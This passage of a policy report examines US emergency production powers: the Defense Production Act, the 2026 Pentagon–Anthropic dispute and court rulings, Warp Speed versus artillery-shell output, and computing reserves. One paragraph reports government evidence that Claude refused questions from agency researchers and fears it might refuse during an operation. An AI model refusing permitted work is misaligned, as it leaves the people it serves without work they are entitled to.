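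In a crisis, several labs might also want to combine their accelerators for one training run, but they could then be sued under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Section 708 lets the president bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement that helps provide for national defense. Companies have a defense against antitrust claims if they prove that their actions fell within the scope of an approved agreement, but they lose that defense if they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

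The official in charge must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before talking to companies about an agreement, and needs the attorney general's approval to begin those talks. Each meeting to develop the agreement requires seven days' notice and a full transcript. The attorney general must then find that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. An approved agreement lasts five years and can be renewed.

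Russell found that in 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had trouble setting up its agreement on medical supplies in time to meaningfully affect the pandemic. Officials attributed this at least partly to the minimum waiting periods. The Transportation Department already has agreements for cargo transport and refueling vessels that it could use in a mass mobilization. Section 708 works best as a hedge when companies sign agreements before a crisis. In June 2026, with munitions supplies already a concern, Trump invoked the section to bring arms manufacturers together, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported.

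### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract that barred using Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not remove its two restrictions.

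On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act so that the military could use the software without the company's agreement. Rozenshtein pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to military supply and the other its technology as essential.

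Anthropic still refused. Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the act and moved instead to a formal supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The government never issued an order under the act, so no court has ruled on whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply.

Both sides explained their reasons more fully in the lawsuits over the designation. Amodei worried that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon argued that Claude might be unreliable in military use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the government's evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted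 that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

The courts have split because Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. In August a federal judge in California held the designation unlawful under one of them, which requires the supplier to have a bad motive. On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld it 2–1 under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that this statute requires no bad motive and that the department's fears were reasonable. The dissenting judge thought both statutes required malicious intent.

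A Pentagon spokesman said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position", and Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. On November 18, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

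The dispute left the military with less AI capacity. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and may bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It could turn to other companies, since several had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work as well. But a government that expects to need every frontier lab in an emergency has reason to settle terms of use with each one beforehand.

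### Can the government compel a new model?

Lawyers disagreed about what Hegseth had threatened to do. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, described it as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture, and as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Rozenshtein thought the government more likely wanted Anthropic to supply the same model without the restrictions in its contract, a more limited demand. The strength of the government's case depends on which demand it was making.

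| What the government demands | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| The existing model, ahead of other customers | Well established |
| The existing model, without the company's usage restrictions | Contested |
| A retrained model, with its built-in limits removed | Weaker and untested |
| A new, more capable model | Weaker and untested |

Rozenshtein's analysis covers the first three demands. The fourth raises the same question as the third, because the company would have to make something it does not yet sell.

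Title I is ordinarily used to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and nobody in the Anthropic dispute contested that use. Whether it authorizes the second demand depends on whether the restrictions are part of the product. The government could argue that Claude without them is the same model on different terms, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't offer Claude without restrictions to anyone, so the government would be ordering a product that does not exist. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock considers neither argument decisive. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government.

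Anthropic might also have pointed to the ban on discriminating against rated orders, which prohibits a supplier from giving the government worse terms than it gives comparable customers. The ban does not entitle the government to better terms, so Anthropic would have complied if it applied the same two restrictions to everyone.

The government's best textual argument for requiring retraining is that the act covers services and defines them to include the development of a critical technology item. The president may also require any person he finds "capable" of performing a contract to accept it, and a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. Baker says that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe companies can be forced to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make.

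Baker himself thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it did not. The Commerce Department's regulation partly supports him, because it lets a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply unless the department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording, and it relied on this principle, known as the major questions doctrine, when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that the act exists to let presidents direct industry. That argument is strong when the government only wants its order filled before other customers' orders, but it weakens as the demand moves further from products the company already sells.

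In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that gave it no specific power to compel production. The Defense Production Act gives the president such a power, so the government would start from a better position than the FBI did. An order to retrain Claude without its limits on weapons and surveillance would also raise a free-speech question that no court has settled. If a company's training choices are editorial decisions, the order could force the company to express values it rejects.

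The appeals court's ruling on the designation might hurt the government in a case about the act. The majority stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and feared that the company might alter the model's design. If the restrictions are in the model as well as the contract, removing them requires retraining, so the government would be making the third demand instead of the second.

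In February, Rozenshtein suggested that the government might not need to win in court if its threat was credible enough to change a company's behavior. The threat did not change Anthropic's. A company that received an actual order would probably comply under protest, because refusing is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. A government trying to match a rival's crash program would therefore have a firm right to run existing models but a doubtful right to order better ones, and it might spend part of its warning time in litigation. Even if it won, it would depend on researchers who could resign.

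### Renewal and reform

Most of the act (Title I, Title III and most of Title VII) was due to expire on September 30, 2025, but Congress extended it through September 2026, according to Rozenshtein. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was still directing money under the act to energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The administration also planned to use the act's funding to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). This spending does not prove that Congress renewed the powers again, because agencies may continue contracts they signed before a lapse.

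If the act lapsed, the president could no longer issue general rated orders or make new purchase commitments. Voluntary agreements and the liability shield are permanent, and a separate law preserves the power to give energy projects priority. Keeping the act ready costs little compared with storing accelerators, but the president can rely on it only if Congress renews it on time.

Critics of the act want to change it in opposite directions. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. FEMA wants more freedom to act quickly, and in November 2024 it proposed loosening the waiting periods for voluntary agreements. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write rules for military AI, and thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable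 selling to the military if rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons had existed. Congress could also apply Baker's point about clear wording by deciding in peacetime whether a president may order a model that no company sells, so that a court would not have to decide during a crisis.

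## Vaccines in 2020 and artillery shells since 2022

Since 2020 the US government has twice tried to multiply the output of an urgently needed product. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine within seven months of the launch of Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine program. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Army set out to make 100,000 artillery shells a month, but it had reached about 36,000 by March 2026. Congress paid for both efforts, and shells are much older and simpler products than vaccines, so neither money nor technical difficulty explains the difference by itself.

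### Making vaccines before the trials ended

The defense and health departments launched Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. They aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

A company ordinarily waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production. Most of the Warp Speed companies began it while trials were still running, a practice called manufacturing at risk, and the government carried much of the financial risk. Suppose a trial takes six months, and preparing a factory and making the first large batches takes five. Doses are ready after 11 months if the company waits for the trial to end before starting production, and after six if it starts both together. But if the trial then fails, most of the money spent on the factory work is wasted. The companies also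 saved time by overlapping trial phases and running some animal studies alongside human trials, though all of them still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials.

The government backed six vaccines. GAO later valued the awards made between March and November 2020 at $12.8 billion. They covered an initial 600 million doses, twice the goal. Each company's first production award was for 100 million doses.

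| Company | First production award | Value | Status on March 27, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | August 2020 | $1 billion | Authorized February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | Trial results announced, authorization not yet requested |
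| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | Results from its British trial only |
| Sanofi | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | Final-stage trials not yet started |

The Pfizer and Moderna contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer took no federal money for development. The government promised to pay $19.50 a dose, but only after authorization and delivery, and could leave the deal at no cost if Pfizer abandoned the vaccine over safety or efficacy. Pfizer therefore manufactured at its own risk, with a guaranteed buyer if it succeeded. Moderna received $430 million in April 2020, mainly for trials, and then a production contract that paid it for reaching milestones before authorization. That contract included a bonus of $3 a dose if regulators authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021, and Moderna beat the deadline by six weeks. The government also bought options on another 400 million Moderna doses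 at $16.50 each.

Officials chose two vaccines from each of three platforms, general methods that a company can adapt to a new virus. They used several platforms because a flaw in a single shared one might have made all six vaccines fail together. If each vaccine had, hypothetically, a 50 percent chance of success and the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the six succeeded would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98 percent. If the two vaccines on each platform always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 88 percent, the same as for three independent vaccines.

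By late March 2021 regulators had authorized three of the six vaccines. The first production awards to the other three companies came to $4.6 billion, more than half the total in the table. The government may not have lost all of that, because it could end the agreements and pay mainly for work already done. Across the whole program, it had committed to pay at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

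The real lead time was longer than the seven months from launch to authorization, because the health department made its first awards in March and April 2020 and research on the new virus began in January. Large-scale supply also came later than the first doses. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March. By March 27 the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, well short of 300 million, and health workers had reported giving 147.8 million of them.

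The vaccine companies were short of factory space, supplies and trained staff. One plant waited four to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had shipped within a week. Officials put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, sped up visas for foreign technicians, and asked the military to lend 16 people as quality-control staff.

### The shell target and the missed dates

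A complete 155 mm round, the standard ammunition for NATO howitzers, has a steel body filled with explosive, plus a fuze, a primer and a propelling charge. The parts often come from separate factories. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States made about 14,000 rounds a month. Ukrainian forces were later firing about 8,000 a day (White 2026, *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*), enough to use a month of that output in less than two days.

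| Date | Rounds per month | Army forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | |
| 2023 | 28,000 | 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | No date for 100,000 finished rounds |

The early forecasts were very optimistic. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* gave the 2023 figure and the forecast that followed. In May 2024, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth was "confident" of reaching 100,000 shells a month by the end of that year (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). The Pentagon's formal deadline was October 2025. In June 2025, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* predicted that the Army would miss it by only a few months.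 A month later, Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) reported that output had not risen in nearly a year.

The March 2026 figure of 36,000 comes from the Pentagon's inspector general. Vandiver (2026), in Stars and Stripes, reported that the Army had spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025. *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*, from the Polish outlet Portal Obronny, reported that an Army representative had confirmed the figure was still 36,000 in July, below the 40,000 the Army had claimed a year earlier. Output may have slipped, or the Army may have been counting differently.

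The United States sent Ukraine more than three million shells. If it produced 36,000 a month, the Army would need about seven years to replace them, even if nobody fired any in the meantime. At 100,000 a month, it would need two and a half years.

### Shell bodies, explosives and the Mesquite plant

The inspector general identified metal shell bodies as the limiting factor. Factories that fill and pack the shells have been easier to expand. The Army put $36 million into a new plant in Kansas that can load 12,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. The Army expects to be able to load 140,000 a month by December 2027, but it can only load as many shells as it has metal bodies for.

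A new General Dynamics factory in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to make 30,000 artillery shell bodies a month. By March 2026 it had made none that met the Army's specifications. ProPublica based its account of the failure on internal documents and interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company and the government. A company spokesman called the reporting false but did not specify any errors.

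In 2022 General Dynamics was the only American maker of 155 mm shell bodies. The Army had tried to bring in another supplier, a small Pennsylvania company, but General Dynamics bought it in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Army could have paid General Dynamics to copy the traditional forging method used at its old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The company proposed a faster option, a production line already available from Repkon, a Turkish firm that had never held a Pentagon contract. Repkon's machines spin and roll the hot steel into shape.

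The line had been designed for the M107, an older shell made from different steel. The Army wanted the newer M795, which is longer and heavier. Repkon, citing privacy, would not let the Army inspect its customers' working lines, and the Army did not require a demonstration that the machines could make an M795 from start to finish. The Army placed its first order in November 2022 and eventually ordered three lines.

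The factory opened in May 2024, 18 months after the first order. Workers told ProPublica that machines cracked the steel and that robot arms caught fire. General Dynamics missed eight deadlines, and in August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. The Army puts the cost at $533 million, while the inspector general counted $469 million.

According to Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, officials at the Army's ammunition office called the project a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity". They had expected adapting the available machines to be faster than ordering new ones for the M795. The contracting command defended its award to General Dynamics without competition, saying that senior officials had approved the arrangement and that nobody had raised concerns with the command at the time. General Dynamics has since agreed to invest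 its own money, reportedly $200 million, and will replace most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like those in Scranton.

Vandiver attributes the shortfall largely to Mesquite, but the plant appears to account for less than half of it. Output in March was 64,000 rounds below the monthly target. Even if Mesquite had supplied its full 30,000 bodies and other factories had finished every one, the Army would still have been 34,000 rounds short. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) lists the older plants in Scranton, Wilkes-Barre and Ingersoll, Canada, as the working suppliers. These plants were also behind. The Army expected them to reach a combined capacity of 71,000 bodies a month by September 2026.

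Shell bodies may not have been the only limit in March. According to White, existing factories were making enough parts for 46,000 rounds a month, 10,000 more than the Army finished. Delays between plants could explain the gap, or some other part of the round may have been scarce. Roaten's 2024 report describes slow starts in the production of explosives and propellants. In July 2025 an Army spokesman blamed the delay on supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

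The Army has ordered a new TNT factory for $435 million, again without competition. The contractor, formerly called Repkon USA, is an American company that Repkon's chief executive helped found. It now describes itself as wholly separate from the Turkish firm.

Under the revised plan, Mesquite would make 20,000 shell bodies a month and other American and Canadian suppliers another 9,000. With the 71,000 from the older plants, the total would be 100,000 a month. Portal Obronny reports that the last 9,000 will probably not be available until the end of 2028, almost seven years after the invasion.

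### The war with Iran and the June 2026 memorandum

By then the more urgent shortage was in missiles. In April 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions against Iran, including Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to KEYT, the center estimated that the military had used at least 45 percent of its Precision Strike Missiles and roughly half of its interceptors for the Patriot and THAAD missile-defense systems. Defense Secretary Hegseth testified that month that replacing the munitions could take "months to years", but in June he called the idea of a crisis "a manufactured story", according to CBS News.

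On June 11 President Trump signed a memorandum under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which shields approved cooperation between companies from antitrust claims. He found that limited capacity, fragile supply chains and slow delivery of parts might impair munitions production, and authorized Hegseth to arrange voluntary agreements and plans of action with industry, subject to the law's usual consultation and approval (Federal Register, 2026). The memorandum did not order missiles or provide money.

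Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant defense secretary for industrial policy, had sought the authority for nine months. He said companies could "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026) reported. Competing firms could discuss workforce, engineering, materials, electronics and parts certification, and officials could use those talks to plan investment and production. Cadenazzi gave the example of solid rocket motors, which have long been in short supply. Ten to 12 companies now want to make them, and he would like to bring all of those companies together to work out how the Pentagon should approach the market.

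Cadenazzi has also compared the agreements to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which commercial airlines supplement military airlift in an emergency (Edwards, *Michael Cadenazzi*, 2026). The comparison overstates what the memorandum provides, because the air fleet gives the military aircraft, while the munitions agreements would give it better information and coordinated plans. The companies would still need orders. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that Trump had not detailed how the agreements would go beyond the administration's existing talks with contractors.

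Money was a larger obstacle. The Pentagon had asked Congress to authorize and fund up to $28.8 billion of multiyear munitions purchases. Congress authorized eight such purchases but did not appropriate the money (NOTUS, *Trump Wants to Scale Up Munitions Production*). Patriot and THAAD production was going ahead under contracts that lacked final prices and terms. In November 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

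### Why the vaccines came faster

Prior research gave the vaccine companies a head start. Officials told GAO that the companies, partly with the government, had developed the intellectual property behind all six vaccines before Warp Speed funded any of them. Some companies could also rely on data from earlier vaccines made on the same platforms. At Mesquite, the Army treated the project as a factory expansion, but it was partly an experiment because nobody had made the familiar shell with that equipment before.

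The government also spread its money better for vaccines than for shells. Sanofi's slow progress did limited harm because Pfizer and Moderna were already delivering. The Army bought three production lines at Mesquite, but all three depended on the same untested machines, so they could all fail together. It also had no other American maker of shell bodies to use instead. A former Army official told ProPublica that ending the contract for default would have taken years in court. A second factory using the Scranton method would probably have opened later than the Army hoped Mesquite would, but it would have protected the Army against the failure at Mesquite.

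Payment terms also mattered, though the evidence on them is mixed. Pfizer, which had its own factories, needed only a guaranteed buyer. The other five companies received federal money for development and were paid for production as they reached milestones. Paying before delivery was therefore reasonable in itself, but Warp Speed's officials also had access to those five companies' plants and could rely less on a company that fell behind. In December 2025 the Army paid General Dynamics $26.3 million for progress on the two Mesquite lines that it had ordered to stop four months earlier.

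The existing production lines were in very different condition. Contract manufacturers across the country could take on vaccine work, although expanding it was still difficult. The Scranton plant was a century old, and officials there complained about how General Dynamics maintained the equipment. The plant had stayed open, so the Army had a warm base, but it was sized for peacetime training and sales. The cost of readiness is hard to isolate in either case, because vaccine companies had done much of the research for other products and the Army kept the shell lines going through ordinary purchases.

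Both surges ran short of specialized inputs, but the vaccine companies' delays mostly lasted weeks. Other industries bought many of the same chemicals and supplies, so the government could use priority ratings to redirect them to vaccine production. Hardly anyone outside the military buys 155 mm shell bodies, so there was little existing output to redirect, and raising production required new capacity. All of these conditions favored the vaccines, so two cases are not enough to tell which mattered most.

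In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes that the government repeat the vaccine program for artificial intelligence. It would set definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, protect the labs from spies and fund a few ambitious research projects. The goal would be an AI system that could make ten years of progress in AI research in one. Laye is certain that such a system would arrive within a year.

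The comparison partly holds, because the government could back more than one of the labs already competing and could guarantee purchases as it did with Pfizer. But Warp Speed is weak evidence for the one-year promise. It accelerated the testing and production of vaccines whose basic methods already existed, and regulators could judge each vaccine by whether it prevented disease safely. Nobody yet knows which method will produce a system that automates research, and Laye's plan begins with the government defining the goal.

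## Computing reserves and standby contracts, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020, government agencies, universities, companies and nonprofits formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to lend computing time to scientists studying the new coronavirus. By October 2021 it had 43 members in several countries, whose machines could together perform more than 600 quadrillion calculations a second. These figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House proposal for a permanent reserve modeled on the consortium.

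### How the consortium worked

Scientists applied through one shared website instead of approaching each computing center separately. Reviewers assessed the proposals, and the consortium matched each approved project to a suitable machine and helped the scientists start using it. By late 2021 reviewers had considered more than 180 proposals, and more than 100 projects were running or complete. Some projects examined the virus's structure, and others worked on possible drugs or planned the delivery of medical supplies.

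The consortium had working procedures within its first week because the machines were already running and the National Science Foundation already had a system for reviewing research proposals. The members also saved time in March by doing without formal partnership agreements. But without agreed rules on intellectual property, the consortium could later support only open research that scientists would publish, which excluded confidential work by drug companies. It was also slow to coordinate with the federal health agencies, and the council thinks earlier contact would have helped projects on patient care.

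Most of this capacity came from other users. Scientists in unrelated fields had to wait, and the staff who ran the machines took on heavy extra work. The council worried that such delays could harm long-term competitiveness but gave no figure for them. Its judgment that the consortium succeeded deserves some caution, because National Science Foundation officials helped write the report. They counted proposals and projects, which does not show how much sooner any treatment arrived.

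### The 2021 blueprint

The council wanted a standing reserve that the government could activate for hurricanes, pandemics, chemical spills and other emergencies. The reserve would also handle sensitive work, including cybersecurity and defense, that the consortium could not take. A program office would sign agreements with members before a crisis and write down the conditions for starting and ending an activation. A separate federal body would approve those conditions. At least once a year, the office would hold an exercise to test the software and introduce computer operators to emergency managers.

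The council put the cost of the program office at $2 million a year and the shared software platform at another $2 million. The machines would cost far more, since each participating agency would need to spend about 20 percent extra on computing. The agency would use the additional machines for its own work in ordinary times and, in return, hand over a much larger share of its system in an emergency.

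Suppose an agency with 1,000 machines joins the reserve and buys 200 more. If the reserve takes half of the 1,200 in a crisis, the agency keeps 600 for its own work, instead of the 500 it would have kept without buying more. The extra machines soften the disruption, but the agency still has 40 percent fewer than before it joined.

Only seven organizations and individuals answered the government's request for comments on the idea. One of them, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, argued that a provider should not be able to refuse when its machines matched a need, whereas the council preferred incentives and voluntary pledges. The company also warned that an emergency might disable the reserve's machines. None of the largest cloud companies replied in its own name, although the council hoped to draw on commercial clouds.

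The council left the next steps to an interagency group, and it is unclear whether the government ever opened the program office. In July 2025 the White House was still telling the Pentagon to negotiate emergency access to computing, so the blueprint had evidently not secured that access for the military.

### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The council compared its proposal to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the US government created in the early 1950s. Airlines pledge specific aircraft, with crews and maintenance, and in return can compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. They keep flying the aircraft commercially until the military calls for them, and the military then pays for the flights it orders.

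Activation has three stages, which cover a regional crisis, a major war in one region, and a national mobilization. This lets the military take a few aircraft without disrupting the whole airline industry. The military has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. It reached the second stage only in the Gulf War and has never used the third. In 2021 it called up 18 aircraft, which carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan.

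The air fleet costs the government little on standby because the airlines want the government's peacetime business. Cloud companies might want that business less. The largest recent request for spy-agency computing was $9 billion, about 8 percent of the $115 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend between 2024 and 2029. A company that can rent every accelerator to private customers has less reason to accept an emergency obligation in exchange for government contracts, so the government would probably have to pay separately for emergency access.

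Commercial data centers cannot switch to classified work as easily as airliners can switch to carrying soldiers, and this became a serious problem for the intelligence agencies in 2026.

### The Pentagon's agreements and the spy agencies' shortage

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Pentagon to prioritize agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure. The agreements should "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency", according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan did not specify how much computing the Pentagon should secure, how quickly companies should provide it, or what the government should pay.

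In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes them as agreements to deploy the companies' products on classified networks and does not mention emergency priority. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has signed any agreement that would decide whose work stops when there are too few accelerators for everyone.

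The intelligence agencies were meanwhile short of computing for everyday work. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that relies largely on unnamed officials, describes a secret request for advanced chips and the facilities to house them. The agencies needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, but had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build suitable facilities. As a result, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

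The administration moved $800 million from other purposes to buy some capacity sooner, but Congress had to approve the $9 billion. Even with immediate approval, the wait would have been long, because Amazon and other providers run the classified cloud in data centers that are physically separate from their commercial ones and follow stricter security rules. They cannot quickly convert a commercial building to secret work. In this case the bottleneck was the lack of a secure building with enough power and cooling, which a stockpile of chips would not have fixed.

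The NSA partly worked around the shortage by using Anthropic's Mythos model, which runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the previous generation. The White House let the agency keep using Mythos for this reason, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A model that can run on older machines is a modest reserve. The agency still needed a contract with the model's owner. New chips alone would not have given it ChatGPT, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA.

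Congress had appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, so the $9 billion request equaled more than a tenth of a year's spending. It is hard to tell whether Congress funded the request because the details are secret. For example, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* puts the committee's budget recommendations in a classified annex.

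In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version of the bill, which ExecutiveGov reported would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models. But an authorization bill only permits spending, and a separate appropriation must supply the money. In late November, Congress was preparing another stopgap budget to avoid a shutdown on December 11. A stopgap normally holds agencies to the previous year's programs unless Congress grants exceptions. Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts* reported that the White House wanted exceptions for munitions, missile defense and warships. These public accounts don't show whether the spy agencies received their $9 billion.

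### NSPM-11 and the reserve of experts

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave officials until September 3 to write a plan for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. The plan should include new high-security facilities and a place to test AI systems, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum does not call for computers kept idle in reserve or a right to take over commercial ones in an emergency. Such arrangements could appear in a classified annex, which was due by the same date.

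The memorandum does order one reserve, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. It gave the government's personnel office 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, so officials could meet the deadline merely by starting work. The White House did not specify the reserve's size, its members' pay, or whether their employers would have to release them. That last question is especially important in a race because the researchers the government would want most would probably work at frontier labs, which would also need them during a crash program. Planners who counted them both as lab staff and as government reservists would repeat the error that Raytheon uncovered with its missile suppliers.

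Funding for the wider program was also uncertain. In June the White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request, mostly for defense. War on the Rocks' *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* argues that the request included no dedicated money for the software that Trump's AI directives require. The article comes from Onebrief, which sells such software and acknowledges its commercial interest.

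The memorandum also addresses the military's dependence on its suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the government relies on computing and models that other organizations own. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. This protects systems that agencies already use but does not give them more accelerators when demand jumps.

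### OpenAI's comparison with oil

Four days after the Times published its article, Lehane cited it in his letter to congressional leaders and urged them to look beyond a one-time payment. He argued that models improve within months while new computing takes much longer to install, so the government should secure future capacity now. Because the letter relies on the article, the two are not independent evidence of a shortage, but the officials who described the problem in the article had no apparent commercial stake in it.

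Lehane conceded that strategic compute differs from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which the US government set up after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. But a country with accelerators already installed could keep running them if a blockade or export ban cut off foreign chips, much as refineries could draw on stored oil.

Unlike oil, computing time cannot be stored. If the government keeps 100,000 accelerators idle for three years, they will still supply only 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day once a crisis begins, because the unused hours are lost.

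A reserve of accelerators also becomes outdated quickly, since Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year. If, for illustration, the performance of the best chip doubles every two years, a reserve of 100,000 five-year-old accelerators would do the work of fewer than 18,000 new ones. Instead of waiting five years to replace the whole reserve, the government could replace a fifth of it each year, which would keep it at about 56 percent of the performance of a completely new fleet of the same size.

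Much of what Lehane requested was dedicated computing for current work, such as running the strongest models to defend infrastructure against cyberattacks. This computing would not be held in reserve, so it could help in an emergency only if officials could interrupt its ordinary work. An agency that filled its new machines with permanent tasks would be better equipped but would have no surge capacity.

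Strategic compute would also make the government more dependent on one seller. The petroleum reserve can buy suitable crude from many producers, and any refinery that handles that grade can use it, but the government would need OpenAI's permission to run the company's models on strategic compute. OpenAI is seeking more defense business, and in November 2026 it hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll. *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*, published by Vipers, linked the hire to the company's efforts to win government contracts. Congress could reduce the dependence on OpenAI by buying machines that run models from several labs, although the ChatGPT problem shows that officials would have to check each model against the chips they planned to buy.

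### What idle and standby computing would cost

The government might prefer a standby contract to owning a reserve of accelerators because the contract could cost less. All prices here are illustrative. Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000 and lasts five years. A reserve of 100,000 then costs $4 billion, or $800 million a year. A company might instead sell the government the right to call on 100,000 of the company's own accelerators for 10 percent of that annual cost, or $80 million a year.

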